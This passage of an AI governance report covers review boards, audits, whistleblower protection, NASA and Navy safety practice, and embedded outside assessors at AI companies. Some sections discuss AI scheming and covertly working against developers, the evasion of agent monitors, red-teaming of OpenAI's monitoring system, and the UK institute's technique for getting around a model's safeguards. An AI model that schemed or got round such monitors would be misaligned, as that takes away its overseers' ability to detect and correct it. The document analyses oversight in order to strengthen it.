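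The board also needs a way to reach the directors without the chief executive's permission. A reporting line that looks independent on paper can still fail. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, one division chief represented the centre, the shuttle programme and the headquarters safety office at important points in the safety process. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that he had to assess his own activities independently. In the three-team company, whoever reports to the directors on the agent's safety should not also work for the executive in charge of the agent.

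Urgent warnings should go to everyone at the same time, so that no manager can hold them back. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a study of how the US government might run its own advanced AI project, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests a model for this: CRITIC, the system American agencies use to send critical intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Directors who received warnings this quickly would also receive more false alarms, and would need an engineer they trusted to help them tell which warnings were real.

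### Dissent and legal protection

A written dissent makes it harder for an executive to claim later that nobody warned her. Its value depends on whether it reaches senior managers and what they do with it. NASA had an anonymous system for reporting safety concerns, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that staff still struggled to get dissenting opinions to senior managers. By contrast, Naval Reactors, which is responsible for nuclear propulsion in the US Navy, sought out minority opinions. If nobody disagreed, its leaders considered it management's job to examine the decision critically.

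Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a dissent channel should have to resolve concerns, not just collect them. She also proposes offering dissenters a surrogate who could argue their case without revealing their identity. Anonymity may be hard to preserve in a small company. If only three engineers understand how the monitor handles file records, anyone who hears a surrogate mention file records can guess who is behind the complaint.

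Recording dissent can also encourage engineers to object to everything, in case something goes wrong later. To discourage this, the board could require dissenting engineers to identify the claim they dispute and describe the evidence that would settle it.

Legal protection is useful when a company breaks its own rules. California's SB 53 already bars retaliation against employees who assess critical safety risks. Some US whistleblower rules cover only disclosures about a "substantial and specific danger". Hastings-Woodhouse suggests extending protection to anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophe. That would suit AI reviewers better, since they are more likely to find signs of increased accident risk than proof that an accident is coming.

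A court usually acts after the damage is done. A reviewer could win her case two years after her dismissal, with the agent in use the whole time. A law that protects people who report a danger also may not protect someone who only refuses to sign. The company could close this gap in its employment contracts by promising reviewers a large fixed payment if it dismisses them over a refusal. Disclosures can also reveal security weaknesses, so reviewers should know in advance which official or regulator can safely receive the details.

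### Caputo's independent agency inside the company

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) combines several of these protections, using independent government agencies such as the US Federal Reserve as a model. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause. The Fed also funds itself with interest on government securities, so it does not have to ask Congress for money. These protections limit a president's power to make the Fed boost the economy before an election.

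Caputo wanted OpenAI to give similar protection to its Safety Advisory Group and its Preparedness Team, which tested models for dangerous abilities. The company's directors would ratify appointments to both. Members would be protected from removal, and their funding would not depend on the company's growth. Both groups would get their authority from the directors instead of the chief executive.

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within days and the company gradually replaced the board. Caputo concluded that a powerful board was not enough. The directors also needed information from safety staff whom the chief executive did not control, and those staff needed a board that could protect them.

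He criticized the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023. The table compares his criticisms with the 2025 version, which appears to be the latest OpenAI has published.

| Caputo's criticism of the 2023 framework | Position under the 2025 framework | Does the criticism still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Company leadership chose the advisory group's members and chair | Leadership still appoints them | Yes |
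| Members changed every year, so the group had little institutional memory | Terms last one year, but leadership may reappoint members | Partly |
| Members had no protection against removal | None is apparent, and leadership can simply let a term end | Yes |
| Directors relied on information from groups that the chief executive controlled | A committee of directors can require reports and has regular contact with safety staff | Partly |
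| The advisory group could recommend doing nothing about a danger that the testing team had found | The group still makes the recommendation, and its chair can decide it alone | Yes |

Reappointment improves the group's memory but gives members a reason to please leadership, which a single longer term would avoid.

Caputo's proposed rules against removing individual members do not clearly prevent a company from closing their team. The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026 exposes this gap.

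A more basic limit of the comparison with government agencies is that a company's directors can abolish a protected review board a month after creating it. Congress creates an agency by law, and a president cannot repeal that law alone. The three-team company could write the protections into its charter, or require 90 days' public notice before any change takes effect. That would at least stop the directors from weakening the board the week before a launch.

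Caputo raises the objection that the independent safety teams he proposes would reduce "energy in the executive", a phrase from American constitutional debate about the value of quick, decisive leadership. He notes that US courts have become less willing to accept independent agencies for much the same reason. He answers that delay is a drawback of regulation, but one worth accepting in an AI company because the profit motive and the public good can conflict, whereas a president is at least supposed to serve the public.

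This answer is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much delay is worth accepting. Suppose a review delays the agent by ten days, at a cost of $3 million a day. If an accident would cost $6 billion, the $30 million delay is worthwhile only if the review reduces the probability of the accident by more than half a percentage point. A thorough review of a new agent could easily do that.

Executives also need speed most in an emergency, when the right decision is usually to stop something. Insulated reviewers need not slow that decision, because the chief executive could keep the power to suspend the agent or cut off its access at any time, and would need the review board's approval only to go ahead. The board should also have a deadline for each decision. If it misses the deadline, the case should go to the directors rather than be approved automatically, because automatic approval would reward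 anyone who could keep the board busy.

### Internal audit and the three lines

The directors also need to know whether these protections work. Schuett describes how companies use internal audit for this purpose under the Three Lines Model, which is a common way to divide responsibility for risk. The people who provide a product form the first line and are ultimately responsible for managing its risks. Specialists in the second line support them, monitor their work and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors form the third line. They report to the directors and take no direct part in the company's core operations.

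In the three-team company, Teams A, B and C would be the first line, and the review board would be in the second. An internal auditor would check how the board worked but would not decide whether the agent was safe.

For example, the board must judge whether the monitor catches enough harmful actions. The auditor checks whether the board received the required test results, whether it answered each objection in writing, and whether the agent went into use only after the board signed. She could check the last by comparing the approval date with the company's server records. This check might have exposed Microsoft's early trial in India, which went ahead before the joint safety board had approved it.

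A clean audit therefore does not mean that the agent is safe, because the board could follow every rule and still misjudge the evidence. But if the auditor had the power to approve the agent, she would later have to audit her own decision.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* considers a broader role for auditors, who might examine the model, the systems around it or the company's governance. Audits of the model provide the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they are expensive, slow down releases and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards. Governance audits are cheap and stay useful for longer, but they cover who makes decisions rather than what the model does.

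Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls, logs and monitoring, fall between these extremes in cost and durability. Ordinary IT auditors have many of the necessary skills. These audits may be the best value for the three-team company, since an auditor would not need to understand Team A's model to notice that Team C's software had stopped recording file reads.

Timing is harder because auditors often work to an annual plan, while figures from 2024 suggest that major AI models came out about every 110 days. An annual audit would examine about three releases, some of them many months after the decision. More frequent audits would catch problems sooner but take more of the safety staff's time. Schuett also acknowledges that internal audit adds friction and that its value depends on whether the auditors can recognise bad practice. An auditor who has only checked company accounts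 might see that the board held a meeting but not notice that nobody asked a difficult question.

### NASA's technical authority

The Columbia inquiry wanted to stop the shuttle programme from relaxing its own safety rules. The journalist Graham Warwick quoted one of the inquiry's members, Stephen Turcotte, as telling reporters that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins."

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* called for an independent technical authority that alone could grant waivers, which are permissions to depart from a technical standard. The authority would also verify that the shuttle was ready for launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

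Two of the authority's other powers are especially relevant to a joint sign-off. It would decide what counted as an anomaly. This mattered because, over 22 years, NASA had come to treat foam strikes as routine maintenance. It would also analyse hazards across the whole shuttle. NASA had not required its contractor Boeing to do this since 2001, and Boeing had analysed only the individual subsystems. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that no person or office in the programme's management was responsible for combining those analyses into a single assessment of risk. Separate approvals in the three-team company would also leave no one responsible for assessing the combined risk.

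NASA put its Independent Technical Authority in the Chief Engineer's office. SpaceRef reported that a group overseeing the shuttle's return to flight judged that this met the inquiry's intent, because it moved technical requirements out of the programme's chain of command. A plan NASA published in 2004 also described a new Engineering and Safety Center that carried out independent tests and reviews. The center partly addressed the inquiry's complaint that safety staff had to argue with people who had more information and better means of analysis.

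Two decades later, NASA again found serious faults in its own decision-making. In June 2024 two astronauts flew to the International Space Station on a test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, which had thruster failures. NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the crew returned on a SpaceX spacecraft the following March, according to Aerospace America. Michigan Public (2026) reported that when NASA released the results of an investigation in February 2026, its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership, not hardware. In a letter quoted by The Space Review, he also wrote that support for the programme had "exceeded reasonable bounds".

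In the Starliner case, having a technical authority evidently did not prevent enthusiasm for the programme from distorting decisions about safety. This does not prove that the technical authority failed, since Isaacman blamed leaders at both NASA and Boeing, and NASA eventually made the cautious choice to fly the capsule home without a crew.

NASA's safety advisory panel has since said that such an authority needs independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, adequate resources and lasting support from leaders, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*. The resources are in doubt at NASA, which cut its workforce by more than 20% in 2025, according to GAO's *NASA* (2026). The panel warned that the agency was losing the technical oversight it needed for its lunar missions, SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural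 and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports. An AI company could likewise weaken its review board by losing the engineers who support it, even if every rule about the board stayed the same.

### The Navy's submarine safety programme

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme has a better record. The Navy created it in 1963, two months after the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep dive with 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last maintenance period, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new technique, on the condition that the work did not delay the vessel. About 14% of those tested were substandard, which suggested that the submarine had more than 400 bad joints. The Navy believes that at least one of them failed and flooded the engine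 room.

SUBSAFE divides responsibility between three independent parts of the Navy's submarine organisation:

- The technical authority sets standards and approves any exceptions.
- Programme managers control cost and schedule, and must show that the submarine meets the standards.
- The safety and quality assurance office audits the work.

Before a submarine goes on sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence to a certifying official. Representatives of the technical authority and the safety office attend, and both must agree with the submission. Any participant can stop the process until someone resolves their concern, and the official must confirm that any dissenting opinions have been discussed. The executive in charge of submarine programmes gives the final signature on a new submarine, so SUBSAFE lets the people who want the vessel take part in the decision but prevents them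 from proceeding alone.

The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 in the next 40 years. Sullivan reported that by 2003 it had lost only one more, USS Scorpion, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Submarines and training also changed greatly over those decades, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to SUBSAFE.

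The programme did have failures. In the mid-1980s, audits and a series of incidents led the Navy to do a wider review, which found that past success had made people complacent. Some had begun to treat the standards as goals instead of requirements. The Navy had created the separate safety and quality assurance office in 1985, more than 20 years after the programme began. Independent offices were not enough to maintain the system, and the Navy now also relies on regular audits and annual training about the loss of Thresher.

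Two features of SUBSAFE would be hard to reproduce in an AI company. First, it covers only a submarine's ability to keep water out and recover from flooding. Inspectors can check a weld against a written standard, but nobody has an equally clear standard for an AI model's intentions. Second, senior managers and designers routinely go to sea on a submarine's first trials, so they share the danger if they have approved a bad joint. An AI executive who approves a flawed agent takes no comparable personal risk.

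The three-team company could still copy SUBSAFE's requirement for evidence. Under SUBSAFE, a part without the proper records cannot be certified, however well it is made. The board could apply the same rule to the agent and reject a team's assurance that it had run a test if the results were missing.

### Distance and knowledge

Protecting reviewers often means moving them further from the builders, which makes it harder for them to understand the system. Aerospace America reported that the Starliner investigation identified a "limited touch" approach to managing Boeing's work as one of the organisational causes, as it left NASA without enough knowledge of the spacecraft. An AI board that met the builders only at formal hearings might have the same problem.

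Sandia, the US weapons laboratory, rotates its own technical experts through an assessment team that reports to its director. According to the National Academies, the team examines the safety, security and reliability of Sandia's systems but is organisationally separate from the work it reviews. Members join for up to three years, so they arrive with recent experience, but most will presumably need another job at Sandia afterwards, perhaps with people whose work they criticised.

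The evidence on how well the team performs is limited. Reviewers at all three weapons laboratories have caught significant faults in their own laboratories' designs or production. But Sandia's in-house reviewers missed the mathematical error that a British outsider found, although the National Academies did not say whether this team had examined it. In another case, reviewers found a problem but their evidence was not strong enough to persuade the production team to pay for a full repair. Sandia also holds some reviews with only outside members, who report to the government and to a committee of the laboratory's board, so they can deliver bad news without going through the director.

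A simple calculation shows how the length of a posting affects the share of serious defects a reviewer reports. Suppose a reviewer who has just left an engineering team notices 80% of serious defects in her first year. As the technology changes, this falls to 70% in her second year, 60% in her third and 50% after that. Suppose also that in her final year she worries about her next job and reports only three-quarters of the defects she notices. The table gives the average share of defects she reports, with and without this worry.

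| Length of posting | Reviewer worries about her next job | Company has guaranteed her next job |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 60% | 80% |
| Two years | 66% | 75% |
| Three years | 65% | 70% |

A permanent reviewer would have no next job to worry about, but the share she reported would fall towards 50%. On these invented figures, two years is the best length for a posting if reviewers still worry about their next job. Guaranteeing that job helps most when postings are short, because the final year is then a larger part of the posting.

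A reviewer's guarantee of a job after her posting has to be specific. If the company promises only "a suitable role", a manager will choose the job two years later, and she may have blocked that manager's project by then. The company could agree on the job with her before the posting starts and, for a year after it ends, bar her from joining any team she reviewed. A small company might not have enough other teams to do this.

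Only some of the board's members need to rotate. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years, while senior headquarters staff regularly move into field positions to keep their knowledge current. The three-team company's board could similarly have a chair with a long fixed term and engineers who rotate every two years. The chair would remember why the board had refused an earlier version of the agent, and the engineers would know how the current version worked.

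### A procedure for the three-team company

The procedure below is this report's own combination of these protections with practices from the weapons laboratories and other industries. No AI developer is known to use it. It covers the decision to move the agent from training to internal use.

The directors appoint a chair from the company's safety department and two engineers from outside the three teams. None of the three gains from a launch, and only the directors can dismiss them. The board controls its own compute. The review then has six steps:

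1. Before anyone has seen the agent's final test results, the board proposes criteria for approval and the directors adopt them. For example, the monitor must receive every action the agent takes, and must catch at least 98% of harmful actions in the integrated test. Someone outside the company keeps a dated copy.
2. Each team submits a safety case for its component within a week. The case lists the team's assumptions about the other components, and the integration owner checks that another team has accepted responsibility for each one.
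3. The teams spend two weeks criticising each other's cases. Every criticism must include evidence or propose a test, and the team under review must reply in writing. The board receives the original criticisms as well as the replies.
4. The board's own staff spend a week testing the integrated system. They choose the tests, including some that the teams have not seen, and check what happens when a component fails.
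5. The board holds a hearing and decides within another week. Each reviewer signs the specific claims she checked, the chair signs the decision, and any dissent goes into the same document.
6. An executive can appeal against a refusal, and a dissenting reviewer can appeal against an approval. The directors decide, and the agent stays at its current stage until they do.

The whole process takes five weeks without an appeal. Team A may object that its model could be out of date by then. The company could shorten later reviews by repeating only the steps that a change affects, but the first review of a new agent should cover everything.

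This process would give several chances to catch Team C's decision to stop recording file reads. Team B's safety case would state that the monitor receives a record of every read. When the integration owner asked Team C to accept responsibility for this, an engineer there might realise that it was no longer true. If nobody did, Team A might notice the gap when testing its own prototype monitor. If the rivals missed it or kept quiet, the board's staff could have the agent open 200 confidential files and count how many reads reached the monitor. None would, so the agent would fail a criterion that the directors had adopted before the tests.

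A defect that nobody thought to write down would be more likely to get through. If all three teams assumed that agents could not communicate with each other, the list of assumptions might omit this, and the board might not test it. The unseen tests and the rivals' criticism offer some protection, but people with similar training may miss the same defects.

The procedure's results also depend heavily on how the directors treat appeals. Under the careful hearing described earlier, the board approved 7.6% of unsafe systems. If the directors then reversed one in 20 of the board's correct refusals, the false approval rate would rise to about 12%. Appeals by dissenting reviewers would offset part of this increase. About 4.9 of the 7.6 percentage points come from systems that the board approved after wrongly dismissing an objection. If the reviewers appealed in every such case and the directors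 upheld half of the appeals, the rate would fall from 12% to about 10%.

Those appeals would also delay some safe systems. The board approves about 22% of safe systems over a mistaken objection, and if the directors wrongly upheld one in ten of the resulting appeals, they would block about 2% of all safe systems. That is a small drawback if a false approval is much worse than a delay.

Three rules would make it harder for an executive to win an appeal through influence alone. The executive should have to present new evidence or identify a specific mistake in the review board's reasoning, and the launch date should not count as either. The directors should hear from the reviewers without the executive in the room. They should also publish the reasons for their decision to the company's staff before the agent goes into use.

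## Outside reviewers with inside access

Under the procedure for the three-team company, the company's own employees and directors make every decision. If they all overlook the same defect, they will not find it by appealing to one another. The company could therefore bring in an embedded assessor, an outsider who works inside the company with agreed access to its models, records and staff.

Outsiders bring their own tools and habits of thought, so they are less likely to repeat the board's mistakes. They can also tell the public things that a company would rather keep to itself. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, note that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they never reported to senior management.

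### Access, questions and publication

An assessor is useful only if she can see the evidence that would reveal a defect, choose to look for it, and get her findings to people who will act on them.

Suppose again that three employees must all approve a system and that they share one judgement half the time. They approve about 16.4% of unsafe systems. Now suppose one of them is replaced by an outsider who is just as good at noticing defects but makes mistakes unrelated to theirs. The two remaining employees both miss a defect 19.5% of the time (0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 9%). The outsider misses 30% of those defects, so the board approves about 5.9% of unsafe systems.

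But she can stop a defect only if she sees the relevant evidence, the agreed scope covers the right question, and her findings reach the decision-makers. If each happens 80% of the time, she stops about 36% of defects (0.7 × 0.8³) instead of 70%, and the board approves 12.5% of unsafe systems. If each happens only 60% of the time, the board approves 16.6%, and the company would have done as well with a third employee. These figures apply only if the restrictions are unrelated to the defects. If a company limited access where its safety argument was weakest, she would stop even fewer defects.

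Reviewers need access to the version that people will use. The UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a general technique for getting around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration.

Outsiders also have trouble asking for evidence they do not know exists. When METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face incident, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. These details come from The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carried reporting by Reuters. Mother Jones reported that the investigators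 relied heavily on AI agents because there was so much material to analyse, and that they acknowledged the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

Even assessors with a right to publish may soften what they write. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted their report.

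Money does not explain this. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies give it free access to models. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who needed the plants' fees, METR needs the companies' permission to come back. Paying an assessor from a neutral fund would not remove that pressure if the developer still chose whom to let in.

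### OpenAI's four assessors

On 9 September 2026, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its agents' failures. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. He promised the evaluators "employee-like access".

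OpenAI had already tried a smaller arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to attack the company's system for monitoring its own agents. The researchers saw internal code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them escorted and did not let the devices they used leave its premises. They found several new weaknesses, and OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected safeguards in use. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

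On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for the first phase of its new programme. Apollo tests whether AI models deceive their developers, Transluce builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire studies models' internal workings. The table draws on OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements as quoted in the newsletter thezvi.

| Assessor | Task | Time and staff | What the public will see |
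|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers that one run | Findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Nothing about models that only OpenAI staff can use |
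| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI said it would give assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the task. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these include source code, model versions saved during training, monitoring systems and discussions with engineers.

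Apollo published the most detailed terms. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its case. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

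The main restriction is on whom Apollo can talk to. OpenAI selects the employees, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches an assessor, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee could not use this route to report a problem in confidence.

### What critics expected

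Critics object that these terms give assessors much less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). She argued that interviews help outsiders find their blind spots. Mother Jones added that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessing team.

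Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the programme a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident. According to thezvi, OpenAI ostensibly dismissed the three for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. Justified or not, the dismissals may make other employees wary of talking to assessors.

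OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said assessors would have deep access to the tools and models most relevant to the safety claims they were checking.

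The company has reason to worry about security. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. METR's *Updates* page discloses that it had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole an access key for publicly available models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

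This concern justifies supervised devices and a record of every file an assessor opens. It is a weaker reason to control which employees she meets, since they already know the secrets and she has agreed not to reveal them. Restricting those conversations mainly protects the company from first hearing about its problems from someone else.

In the three-team company, the assignments would also leave the same kind of gap as component approvals, because none of the four reviewers would be assigned to check Team C's permission software or combine the four sets of findings. METR's first assessment and those by Transluce and Goodfire would all concentrate on Team A's model, its training or its tests. Apollo would come closest to examining the whole agent, because it would study both the model's behaviour during internal use and whether the safeguards could detect the reasoning behind sabotage. The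 engineer who knows that Team C stopped recording file reads might not be on the approved list, because the assessments concern models and monitoring, not storage.

METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. A further METR assessment of the monitors may be broader, but the two organisations have not agreed on its scope. A suspicious outsider would probably ask first whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, but according to thezvi, none of the assessors will check this.

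### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic went further towards keeping its own promise in October 2026, when it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or details of model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

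METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without permission. Anthropic may require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted material.

These terms followed a dispute. Amodei had said in September that outsiders should publish their main findings "without editorial control", but Reuters reported that on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies were worried that assessors might carry trade secrets to competitors, and discussed having employees watch the assessors work and barring them from assessing two developers at once. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed. Anthropic said Reuters' account did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

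Anthropic has so far given this access only to METR. It is creating three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. One of them, the non-profit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions. Anthropic chooses the evaluators, but Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that they must be independent of the company, for example by holding no shares in it and receiving no funding from it.

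METR's terms would suit a review of the combined agent far better than Apollo's. An assessor who can open internal systems and talk to anyone might hear from Team C that it had cut its storage bill, then ask Team B whether the monitor still received file reads, even if her contract didn't mention that question. The ban on model architecture matters less for this kind of defect, though it could prevent METR from checking whether a change to the model made its reasoning harder to monitor.

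METR has also looked beyond single models. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* studied the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on a version of Anthropic's February risk report that contained five passages missing from the public one. METR also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on evidence the public cannot see, so that readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

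### Reviewing DeepMind's argument from outside

Outsiders can do some useful review with hardly any inside access if a developer publishes its safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend).

DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: hiding its actions as well as the most skilled humans can, and understanding its own circumstances (situational awareness). Showing that the model lacked either one would therefore be enough. DeepMind tested for both and concluded that the model was not capable enough to cause such harm.

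Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on this argument for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and was able to comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with them. The reviewers first read the argument separately and wrote down their concerns. Then they worked through its structure, looking for "defeaters", or doubts that could overturn a claim. They also drew up their own list of ways the model could cause harm and tried to build arguments for the opposite conclusion.

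The reviewers found the weakest part to be the premise that a model would need exceptional stealth. DeepMind supported this premise by claiming that ordinary oversight prevents humans from causing severe harm. The reviewers pointed to two failures that required no stealth. A faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024, and an error at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 caused it to send out more than four million orders in 45 minutes.

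The Knight Capital example is weaker than it looks because the firm's loss of more than $460 million was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike crash passes that threshold and seriously challenges the premise. DeepMind could answer that the crash was an accident, but a model could deliberately cause the same damage with an update that looked like an ordinary mistake.

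Several other gaps concerned what the case covered:

- DeepMind had not defined severe harm.
- It had not stated whether "the model" included the tools, memory and safeguards around it.
- "Internal deployment" might mean a small research group or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
- The case did not explain what new behaviour would make it invalid, although developers try to improve some of the same abilities that would undermine it.
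- The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had used the case to decide on a launch, or whether it was only research.

Some of these answers may exist in documents that DeepMind did not publish, so the review cannot show that the company failed to consider them. It does show how much an outsider needs besides the argument itself. The reviewers recommend that developers provide a description of the system and its surroundings, an analysis of hazards, and a statement of the decision that the case supports. Reviewers should then make their own list of dangers before relying on the developer's. They also reported that a formal method for weighing the evidence forced them to think carefully but produced nothing they could use directly.

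A joint safety case needs to describe the whole system. If Team A wrote a convincing case about "the agent" without saying whether "the agent" included the monitor, an outsider could not tell which of Team B's promises the case relied on. The review also covers damage that an earlier model has left in a company's safeguards, which an assessor who examined only the newest model would miss.

### Compliance reviews and assurance levels

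Homewood and colleagues propose a different job for outsiders. The outsiders would do a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its own safety framework but not whether the framework is good enough, as an adequacy review would. The proposal has three versions.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | The accounting firm with an AI evaluation firm | The accounting firm with subject experts |
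| Evidence | Public documents and organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also working records, monitoring systems and code |
| Public disclosure | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fails | No delay | Certain actions wait until a few key areas comply | Certain actions wait until key areas comply |
| Timing | When the occasion arises | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

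A compliance review can cover several teams at once because a framework applies to the whole company. It could find that an executive had skipped the review board, or that Team B had never run a required test. It might also show rival developers that the company was keeping its promises, and they might then feel less pressure to rush.

However, a reviewer can enforce only what the framework contains. If the three-team company's framework, like the policies described earlier, had no rule for components from rival teams, the company could pass the review without anyone checking whether the log was complete. The minimalist version would be particularly weak, because an accountant would see only an organisation chart and not the log. Homewood and colleagues warn that an inaccurate review could create a false sense of security.

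*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels that the public could use to judge how thorough an audit was. They range from AAL-1, in which auditors examine particular systems for a limited period, to AAL-4, in which they continuously verify a company's claims using methods designed to withstand deliberate deception. At higher levels, auditors rely less on the company's word. Together with the paper's rules on disclosing financial ties and waiting before moving between auditor and company, these levels would help readers distinguish a six-week study of selected tests from employee-like access, both of which are now called embedded assessment.

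For a joint sign-off, the grade should apply to the integrated system, not to Team A's model alone.

### Power to delay a launch

No outside reviewer in these arrangements is known to have the power to block a model. OpenAI's assessors and METR at Anthropic can publish their findings, and DeepMind's reviewers published theirs long after the model was in use. A compliance reviewer might trigger a delay, but only if the company had agreed to one in advance.

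The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does little to change this. Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the one-page document in late September 2026, and Trump called it "morally binding". Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the accord does not specify how reviewers should work, so a company can decide how much they see. OpenAI said in November that its four agreements supported its commitments under the accord. In a public letter, more than 200 researchers have asked for stricter conditions, including broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

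Publication can still put pressure on a company, but it often comes late. METR published its reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. By then, a board that wanted to consider such criticism would already have decided on internal use.

The three-team company could give its assessor a limited power to delay the agent. The directors would not consider it until she had watched the integrated tests, added some of her own and written down whether she objected. If she objected, the company would delay the agent for two weeks while the board investigated. On the earlier figures, the delay would cost $42 million, which is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of a $6 billion accident by more than 0.7 percentage points. If the directors then overruled her, she could publish her objection.

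A full veto would offer more protection in theory, but it would give the company a stronger reason to choose an agreeable assessor. The trial in Gujarat suggests a remedy. Several developers could pay into a common fund, and someone independent could assign assessors to each company at random. An assessor who had annoyed Anthropic could then still expect work at OpenAI. Developers would have to entrust their most valuable secrets to people they had not picked, which is probably why none has yet offered to do this.
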